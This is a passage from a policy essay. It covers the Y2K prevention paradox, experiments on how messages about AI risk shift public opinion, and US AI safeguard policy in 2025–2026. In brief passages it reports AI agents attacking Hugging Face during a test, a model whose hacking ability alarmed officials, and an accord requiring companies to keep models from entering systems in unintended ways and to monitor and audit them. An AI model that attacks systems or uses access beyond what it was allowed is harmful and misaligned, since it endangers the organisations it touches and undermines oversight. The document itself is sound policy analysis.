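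The comparison is therefore good evidence against the most frightening forecasts. It does not show how many of the cheap, late repairs were necessary.

### The prevention paradox

When prevention works, necessary repairs are hard to tell from unnecessary ones. This is the prevention paradox.

Suppose someone thinks the date fault is equally likely to be serious or trivial. Suppose also that after everyone repairs their computers, the chance of a quiet new year is 95% if the fault is serious and 99% if it is trivial. After a quiet new year, this person should still think there is a 49% chance that the fault was serious, only slightly less than the original 50%.

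Now suppose nobody repairs anything, and the chance of a quiet new year is 10% if the fault is serious and 95% if it is trivial. A quiet new year should then reduce the probability of a serious fault from 50% to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why unrepaired computers are so informative about how serious the fault was.

Some of those computers did fail. American healthcare providers sent Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and an official traced most of them to providers that had not upgraded their systems. Shops that had not installed a free update to their payment software charged customers twice. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings where nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. These failures show that the fault was real, but they were mostly a nuisance. The Senate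 committee did not say how many organisations skipped an upgrade and had no failures, and the failures in shops and lifts do not show what would have happened to an unrepaired national payment system.

In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, test results pointed to 0.001%, or 10 chips in a million instead of 20,000 to 30,000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center adds that when equipment with such a chip "failed", it often gave managers wrong information without interrupting the service. The fear of embedded chips was greatly exaggerated, though people learned this partly from tests they had paid for.

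A list of the faults that testers found in ordinary software, with the harm each would have done, could settle much of the remaining dispute. Evaluators could also have run unrepaired copies of important programs with the clocks set forward, even after the new year. In *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) distrusts anecdotes about serious faults found in testing. The Australian government published only a 17-page report on a national effort that cost an estimated A$12bn. In *Y2K*, Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event that hardly anyone had changed their mind, and that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the problem or the response.

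The evidence supports part of each reading. Large financial and administrative systems needed repair, but much of the checking of minor systems and embedded chips was unnecessary in hindsight. Nobody can say with confidence what share of the money went to unnecessary checks.

Quiggin argues that the evidence was sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of that year. If Americans had stopped all their repairs at the start of 1999, they would have saved about $29bn that year, plus whatever they spent later. But they had probably already spent most of the Los Angeles Times' total of $114bn.

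### The price of alarm

Brown and Campbell point out that the American economy was close to full employment, so repairs took money and workers away from more productive investment. Organisations got some of this back, because they replaced old equipment they would eventually have had to replace anyway, and many made their first complete list of the systems they used.

Repairs could also do damage. When the telephone company Ameritech updated its software, it introduced so many errors into Milwaukee's phone book that it had to reprint the government listings. Organisations gave outside contractors access to sensitive systems, which created security risks. Fear also caused at least one bank to run out of cash and close for a day. The Australian Treasury had warned that a loss of business and consumer confidence appeared to be the greatest immediate threat, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's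 call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

A false alarm may also make people ignore the next warning. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, recalls that self-described climate sceptics mostly went along with the Y2K scare beforehand, but began citing it as an example of needless panic as soon as the new year passed quietly. The IPA, an Australian think tank, was doing so by 15 January 2000. This shows that people can use a false alarm to argue against later warnings, but not that the argument persuades anyone.

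False alarms seem to have done little to reduce worry about 2000. Some people had predicted computer failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999. Both days passed without incident, and Quiggin complains that this did not make anyone less worried. After the Y2K episode, the Senate committee thought the experience had made executives take computer security more seriously.

AI developers could leave better evidence than the Y2K repairers did by recording the dangerous faults their tests catch and what each fault would have caused. People could then judge the safeguards by those records as well as by whether a disaster happened.

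## Experiments on how messages about AI change opinion

The cases so far come from other fields, but several research teams have tested messages about AI. Most showed members of the public a short text and then asked their opinions. Researchers have tested several times whether such texts change how dangerous people think AI is or how strongly they support safeguards, but have hardly ever tested whether the texts change spending.

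### Warnings about catastrophe

Critics often say that warnings of human extinction distract people from harms AI already does, such as bias and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

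The catastrophic headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses. In the third, readers rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

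A message can change perceived risk, though a few headlines change it only slightly. People can also take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a ministry cannot spend the same money on two things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the result about worries does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about benefits came closest to reassurance, but their article does not report whether those headlines reduced support for AI policies.

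### Optimism about jobs and energy

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured how optimistic messages about AI affect support for policy. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed most of them a statement by a fictitious politician about AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both. Participants had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before they could continue.

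In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The petitions' texts matched the statements. The table shows how much each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
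| Pessimistic | +6.7 | no significant change |

The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention, as the complacency argument predicts, but only by about 4%. All of the reduction came from people who were already pessimistic. Elvik similarly expected drivers to relax only about dangers that had made them careful. Most of the drop in willingness to sign petitions was for the pessimistic petition. The optimistic statement did not reduce support for constraints on big technology companies. If anything, all three statements slightly increased it.

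The balanced statement resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's position more closely because it combined hope with protective policies. It made people want more intervention. It also made them less willing to sign a petition, but nearly all of that drop was for the petition to promote AI.

This is some of the best evidence on reassurance about AI, but the statements were about jobs rather than accidents or misuse. Each also came with a promise, so some readers may have been agreeing with the politician's policy without feeling any safer. The effect also seems to have been brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention.

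Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI could save energy and others that it consumed a great deal. On scales from −100 to 100, the message about savings raised belief that AI would help the environment by 20.5 points and lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2. The message about consumption lowered that belief by 29.4 points and raised support for regulation by 5.4. In both cases, support moved about a fifth as far as belief, though the comparison is rough because a point on one scale need not equal a point on the other.

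According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point fall was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069), even with a one-sided test, which makes it easier for an effect in the predicted direction to count as significant. The positive messages much more clearly raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, by 15.4 points. Reassurance may therefore increase the use of a technology more than it reduces support for controlling it, and wider use can create a need for more safeguards.

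### Parents who saw the risk and paid anyway

People's stated opinions may not match what they do when money is at stake. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription (worth $60) to a leading AI model for their child's schoolwork. Some parents could actually receive the subscription, under rules that made it in their interest to answer honestly. All the parents had read that AI improves students' performance on writing tasks while they are using it. About half had also read that students with access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it.

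On average, parents who read the warning thought that AI would harm students' skills, while the others still thought it would help. The two groups were willing to pay about the same, but 57% of the warned parents would have preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

Fear of falling behind probably explains the difference. Parents offered to pay over 60% more when they imagined that 80% of other teenagers used AI than when they imagined that 20% did. In another experiment, a stronger warning reduced what parents would pay, but they still offered more when more of their child's peers used AI.

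An AI company with competitors may be in a similar position. Its directors could recognise a danger, refuse to pay for a safeguard that their rivals do without, and still welcome a law that binds everyone. Reassurance would then cause harm mainly by weakening support for the law. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it made people more worried instead of reassuring them, and buying a subscription for a child is not much like deciding a company's safety budget.

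### Harms that people can picture

Calling AI ordinary could even increase support for safeguards, if it directs attention to harms that people find easier to imagine than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which in each set was the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. The study had no control group, so it only compares messages with each other and cannot show whether the lowest-ranked ones would still prompt more action than no message. The researchers also wanted to mobilise the public, and they measured what people found compelling, not what they then did.

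*Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports that, in an experiment with Chinese internet users, scenarios about losing personal property reduced acceptance of generative AI more than scenarios about losses to society did.

Real events can make catastrophe easier to picture too. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups that a consultancy ran on how to persuade people that AI needs regulation. The consultancy had expected to start with everyday concerns and move on to catastrophic risks, but found that catastrophe seemed plausible to participants only after they heard about actual harm, in this case the recent attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so this is only suggestive evidence of how people reason.

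The closest test of a description like "normal technology" compared definitions of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to focus on AI as sentient or conscious. That understanding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool, but people who stop fearing a conscious machine may still fear fraud or surveillance.

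### What opinion surveys can show

Many Americans are worried about AI, and most want more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. Sixty-five percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

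Worry about AI can be correlated with support for regulation without causing it. Suppose that half of 1,000 people distrust large companies. Among the distrustful, 80% fear AI and 80% want it regulated, and among the rest both figures are 20%. Suppose also that, within each half, fear makes no difference to what people want. Overall, 68% of those who fear AI will still want regulation, compared with 32% of those who do not. Calming the fearful in this example would not change anyone's view of regulation, because distrust causes both the fear and the support for regulation. Support for regulation can also lead to worry, since people who already favour regulation may be readier to believe that AI is dangerous.

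Question wording also matters. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Someone who accepts the normal technology thesis could agree with that statement.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed survey answers as a network of connected opinions. People's views on whether current European Union policy was adequate were among the strongest predictors of their support for legal requirements for AI. The analysis shows only which answers go together, but if the connection is causal, telling people that existing rules are enough may be more damaging than telling them that the danger is small.

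### Legislators and managers

Very few experiments have involved the people who decide on safeguards. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some offices received a story, some expert information, and others only background on the organisation that sent the email. Compared with the background information, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' own summary, describes one story about competition between the United States and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators engaged equally with economic and ethical messages.

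Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending an online seminar. The study therefore shows what gets a legislator's attention, which comes before any change in perceived risk. A legislator might click on the story about China to argue for either fewer rules or more.

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 1,000 American managers. They told some of them about existing or proposed AI regulation, then asked all of them how they would divide a budget. Managers told about a general AI law said they would put 3 percentage points more of the budget into developing an AI strategy, mostly by spending less on training staff and buying AI software. They also said they would use AI in about 16% fewer business processes.

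The budgets were hypothetical, and having a strategy is different from having safeguards. The researchers also varied news about regulation rather than descriptions of danger. But every version of the news made managers attach more importance to safety and accidents, which suggests that rules can raise concern as well as result from it. Reassurance that stopped a government from regulating might therefore make companies less careful, even if their managers never heard it.

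### Testing the "normal technology" description

No experiment appears to have measured how calling AI a normal technology affects what officials spend on safeguards. Such a test looks feasible. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. Lawmakers have also agreed to briefings on AI. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes asking British parliamentarians to support a statement about extinction risk, and the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to its *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI did not assign the briefings at random, so lawmakers who were already worried may have been more willing to attend.

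A researcher could randomly give officials one of three briefings of equal length:

1. A neutral account of what AI does, with no view on how dangerous it is.
2. The same account, plus the claim that AI is a normal technology that people can keep under control.
3. The same account and the same claim, plus a list of the safeguards that control requires, such as incident reporting, independent audits and technical staff for regulators.

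Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of reassurance alone, and comparing the last two would show whether the list changes that effect. A fourth group could hear an alarming briefing for comparison. Officials who share an office should all receive the same briefing, because they will talk to each other.

Each official would then divide $100m between specific AI safeguards and other public needs. With the safeguards listed separately, the researcher could see whether reassurance reduces total spending on them or shifts money from some to others, and independent experts could judge whether the new mix is better. To give the choice real consequences, the researcher could pick one official at random and distribute a smaller, real sum in the proportions that official chose. The researcher should ask officials how likely they think a disaster is and how well they think safeguards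 work only after they have divided the money, because asking first would remind them of the danger.

The main difficulty is finding enough officials. Suppose they give safeguards $20m on average, with a standard deviation of $15m, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a $3m cut at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15/3)² = 392 people

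Three groups would need nearly 1,200 participants. With only 279 lawmakers, the study could detect a cut with the same reliability only if it were at least about $6m, or nearly a third of the safeguards budget. A realistic study would probably have to include legislative staff, civil servants and company risk managers, and analyse them separately in case they respond differently.

A budget exercise also leaves out lobbying, deadlines and the other people who have to agree, so the researcher could return a year later and compare the groups' real budget requests, staff numbers and proposed rules. If the reassured officials allocated less in the exercise but requested just as much in practice, the description would have changed their opinions without weakening safeguards.

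## United States AI policy, 2025 to 2026

No researcher has yet given officials different briefings on AI risk and compared the budgets they then set, so the evidence about policymakers has to come from what they said and did. In 2025, President Trump's advisers told the public that fears of rapid AI progress were overblown. In 2026, new AI models frightened some members of his government. If investment in safeguards follows perceived risk, it should have been low in 2025 and risen in 2026.

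### From the essay to the slogan

The normal technology thesis reached one policy audience directly, through a slide presentation on the World Bank's website that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. In it, Narayanan asks how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks and answers, "We have work to do but we're on track". He advises policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", where diffusion means the spread of AI into everyday use. A listener who remembered only "on track" would have had little reason to ask for a bigger safety budget.

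Others shortened the argument further. A course page at Aalborg University in Denmark summarises it as the claim that existing institutions are "sufficient to maintain human control". The course assigns about 6,500 of the essay's 15,000 to 18,000 words and omits the part about risks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour ordinary institutions but want governments to strengthen them. The page does ask students what gaps Danish institutions have.

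Paul Ohm, a law professor who admires the essay, predicted in a June 2026 review for Jotwell that its title would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". He likes the title because it puts the burden of proof on people who claim AI is unlike any earlier technology. He thinks it suits both state legislators who want to keep their own AI laws and people who oppose drastic new ones. The title therefore need not favour deregulation. But Ohm also takes the essay to mean that laws against the catastrophic harms of far more capable AI would be premature, and an official could easily stretch that into a reason to postpone safety laws in general.

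Trump's advisers also made reassuring statements. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, said in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that several companies were competing vigorously, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to race ahead of the others. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been "a distraction and harmful" and that events had effectively disproved it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), Krishnan told a conference that September that winning the AI race was a matter of market share.

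Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes a March 2026 Senate hearing on AI safety, entitled "Less Hype, More Help", at which industry witnesses presented AI as a way to fill labour shortages and save lives.

There seems to be no public record of a senior official citing Narayanan and Kapoor as the reason for a decision about safeguards. The nearest thing to a link is a complaint in the blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that everyone at a May 2025 hearing treated AI as "a (very important) Normal Technology". That description is the blogger's, and the senators may never have read Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

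### Which came first

Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, according to Fortune (2025). That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, so revoking it reduced safeguards. Vice President Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris the following month. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said in a speech a year later that Vance had wanted to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

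Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after Trump revoked the order. Two weeks later, Axios (2025) wrote that the focus on AI safety was "all but dead in D.C." The essay therefore cannot have caused the change of direction, though it may have made the change easier to defend.

Despite the timing, reassurance in general could still have influenced the policy. Fortune traces the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 to ideas that first took shape on the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires, some of whom had backed Trump's campaign. Sacks, a technology investor, co-hosted one of these podcasts. Such investors could have persuaded Trump with reassurance, or used it to justify a policy that he and they already wanted.

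### Derek Thompson's question

By 2026, the word "normal" had become part of the argument over AI policy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published on 6 May, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI and then asked, "But what if it's wrong?" He agreed with them about the economy. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he thought many bitter disputes about AI policy were really disputes about whether AI was normal.

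Thompson could understand either treating AI as normal and letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and stopping companies from selling products that were too dangerous. He took the second view on risk because new models can develop abilities their makers do not expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered him later that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They pointed out that their economic argument does not apply to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for companies to reorganise their work around AI. Steady employment figures are therefore no evidence that hackers will be slow to use AI, and the thesis does not support officials who take comfort from them.

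In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against "extraordinary intervention," which has three features: the government acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They accept that such restrictions were somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons, which require enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent ingredient, and they estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain only a few months.

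They call for extending bug bounties, payments to people who report software flaws, beyond technology companies' products. They want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids. They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

They concede that society's adjustment to the internet was rough, that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might plausibly have reduced the damage. They also call the American government's work on resilience "underwhelming". In their view, it had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. This argument is much less comforting than the slide's phrase "on track".

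### The safeguards in December 2026

The table compares measures that Narayanan and Kapoor support with the federal position in early December 2026.

| Safeguard | Federal position |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure of safety measures | No general duty on AI developers; several bills would create one |
| Incident reporting | No mandatory system for AI; several bills would create one |
| Independent audits | Voluntary; six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December |
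| Whistleblower protection | No AI law provides it |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models under voluntary agreements with most leading developers |
| Civil cyber defence | An order of 2 June 2026 aims to strengthen federal capacity and create a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Trump ordered a revision of the existing framework in May 2025; a study of biosecurity risks began in October 2026 |

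AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules for high-risk models and continuous independent evaluation among the leading proposals in Congress. Lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the government's standards agency and is meant to warn the government and the public about flaws in new models. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner says tools like the Center's testing agreements were, until recently, the backbone of the administration's light-touch approach. But signing an agreement takes few resources. The Center's budget and staff would be a better measure of investment, because they limit how many models it can test and how thoroughly.

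Cyber defence is the clearest federal addition, and the sort of safeguard Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the clearinghouse is supposed to help government and industry find and repair important vulnerabilities together. However, officials created it because a new model had alarmed them, so it is not an example of reassurance directing effort towards better safeguards.

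### Could the government have done more?

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the lack of investment to weak state capacity, a government's ability to make and carry out decisions. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many hospitals, utilities and local governments to improve their defences. In the United States, too many people and procedures can block each of these steps. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can sometimes do it alone. It also feels fair, because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

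In May 2026, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* a turf clash over the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had frightened officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought a senior White House cyber official was moving too slowly. A month later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the government's AI team as taking shape "on the fly".

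Congress has also found it easier to restrict chip sales than to require incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. But a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had given them an unusual reason to act quickly.

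The White House also opposed safeguards that others were willing to provide, which weak capacity cannot explain. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It would also have given whistleblowers a right to sue. These measures are close to those Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

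The federal government could have left Utah's bill alone without money, expertise or cooperation between agencies. The episode also shows a difference between Trump's policy and the normal technology thesis, because officials following the thesis would have had reason to welcome most of the bill.

The many veto points in American government can block the removal of safeguards as well as their adoption. By December 2025, Congress had twice refused to override state AI laws, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported, and the administration turned to executive action instead.

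Reassurance can do harm even where capacity is weak. Suppose a new safeguard needs five separate approvals, each with an 80% chance. The chance of getting all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If reassurance lowers each chance to 70%, the total falls to 17%, about half. The chance for a measure that needed only one approval would fall from 80% to 70%. This assumes that the five decisions are independent and that the reassurance reaches all five people, which it may not. If one of them would refuse anyway, the beliefs of the other four make no difference. But a system that requires many approvals has many people who can block a safeguard because they think the danger is exaggerated.

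### The order Trump did not sign

The alarm over Mythos tests whether greater perceived risk leads to more safeguards. The Information reported that the alarm spread from banks to intelligence agencies. By early May, the administration seemed to be embracing forms of oversight it had earlier rejected (Fortune, 2026). Officials drafted an executive order on government testing of advanced models, and the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign it on 21 May.

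Trump indefinitely postponed signing the AI safety executive order. Lee, Ramsden and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, recall that two technology journalists had said six days earlier that the government's permissive attitude "just did not survive contact with reality". They write that the journalists were right to see a conflict but that the permissive attitude survived it.

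People gave at least three explanations for the postponement. Trump cited rivalry with China, saying that America was leading and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks, by then no longer the AI czar, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had played key roles in lobbying Trump not to sign. A source told Lawfare that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

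Rivalry with China is a plausible but flexible explanation. In December 2025, the same administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which seems at odds with protecting a lead. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that Krishnan defended chip exports on the grounds that they take revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and so slow their progress. Officials could therefore cite the race as a reason to sell chips or to withhold them. Both times, they chose the policy that Nvidia and other American technology companies were likely to prefer.

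Lobbying fits the timing better, since the executives and advisers spoke to Trump shortly before he changed his mind. But the industry was divided. According to Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with companies governing themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI had once asked Congress for regulation, but told senators in May 2025 that requiring approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

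Reassuring the public about AI risk can be a form of lobbying. CIO Dive reported that Sacks, speaking at a conference for business technology leaders, complained that his side was "losing this perception battle" to AI doomerism and asked the audience to get organised and speak out for industry. He evidently believed that public fear would affect policy. If he was right, companies have good reason to try to make AI seem less risky.

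The word "doomers" in Lawfare's account suggests another way reassurance could have weakened the order. Someone who thinks doomers have been proved wrong may reject a proposal because doomers support it, without considering what it would do. Hannity gave his viewers a similar reason to ignore warnings about Covid-19. Lawfare called the AI proposal about as mild as any serious response to the risk could be. But this account comes from one anonymous source, and a president who dislikes regulation might have refused to sign anyway.

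Alarm eventually led Trump to sign a softer order on 2 June, which set up the clearinghouse and gave companies a 30-day window to submit new models voluntarily. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) calls it a "small but meaningful shift", because the White House now accepted that government could help make AI secure. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* is more sceptical and warns that rivalry between agencies could undermine the order.

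So perceived risk rose sharply in part of the government, but safeguards increased only a little. One reason may be that the alarmed officials, such as Bessent, did not make the final decision. The man who did still worried more about slowing the industry than about the risk.

### States and Europe

California, New York and Illinois faced the same technology and public argument as the federal government, and each passed AI laws during these two years. All three have Democratic governors and legislatures, so party politics may explain the difference as well as state capacity does. Utah's bill shows that some Republicans wanted similar rules. The White House's opposition did not turn Republican voters against Fiefia, who won a state Senate primary in June 2026 with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

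*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia told a panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not. Greater fear than Congress's does not seem to have been state lawmakers' motive. If Fiefia is right, federal inaction encouraged some of the safeguards that states adopted, and a federal law could remove them. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June 2026 House proposal that would have suspended such state laws for three years, and a safety group's complaint that it did too little about advanced AI.

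A government can delay safeguards for reasons other than reassurance about AI risk, so a delay alone is not evidence of complacency. The European Union, for example, postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

### The White House accord

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and other incidents followed. The most prominent federal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the heads of six technology companies on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out what the companies agreed to do:

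1. Monitor their models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. Maintain an internal team that checks this monitoring and fixes problems.
3. Have outside auditors assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of the board review the audits and make sure that the company acts on them.

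A company that did all this well would be safer, but the one-page accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's four parts requires a company to report incidents to the government or protects whistleblowers.

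Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order, under which the government would examine models before release if companies volunteered them. Under the accord, which the White House endorsed after a summer of worse incidents, companies choose and pay their own examiners. Japan's regulators had similarly left preparations for severe accidents to the power companies.

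On the same day, Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The administration had adopted the vocabulary of people who consider AI far from a normal technology, but it still preferred cooperating with companies to regulating them. The White House said the new term captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so the framing was still reassuring, and more flattering than "normal".

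The officials most associated with the reassuring message had mostly gone by then. Axios reported in June that Sacks was stepping back from daily involvement and Krishnan was preparing to leave. If the policy had depended on their arguments, it might have changed after they left, unless they still influenced it from outside, as Sacks did in May.

The government followed up the accord on 4 October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. By 16 October the force had met and commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, and the force is considering how existing liability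 law applies to them. Liability could be more effective than the accord, because it gives companies a reason to take care even if their directors do not fear AI's risks.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to setting minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. Two months after the accord, alarm had produced commitments with deadlines, which go further than an announcement but are not yet working safeguards. Published audit findings would be the best evidence that the controls exist, but the accord does not appear to require companies to publish any.

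### Voters and the new Congress

The public was much more worried than the White House. In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though some of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than AI accidents.

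New safeguards could follow in 2027. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to investigate incidents and write bills. Representative Lori Trahan is revising her FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, and the new version would override only weaker state laws. If Congress passes such rules, public alarm will have led to mandatory safeguards after all, by way of an election and at least a year after Mythos appeared.

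But Trump could veto them. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, and Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If everyone voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Whether most voters are frightened may therefore matter less than whether a few dozen Republicans in Congress, or the president, come to think the danger is serious.

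## AI companies before and after the incidents of summer 2026

The American government has left most AI safeguards to the companies that build AI, so it matters what makes those companies invest in safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic are a hard test for the complacency argument because both had described AI as potentially catastrophic. If investment follows perceived risk, they should have been unusually well prepared.

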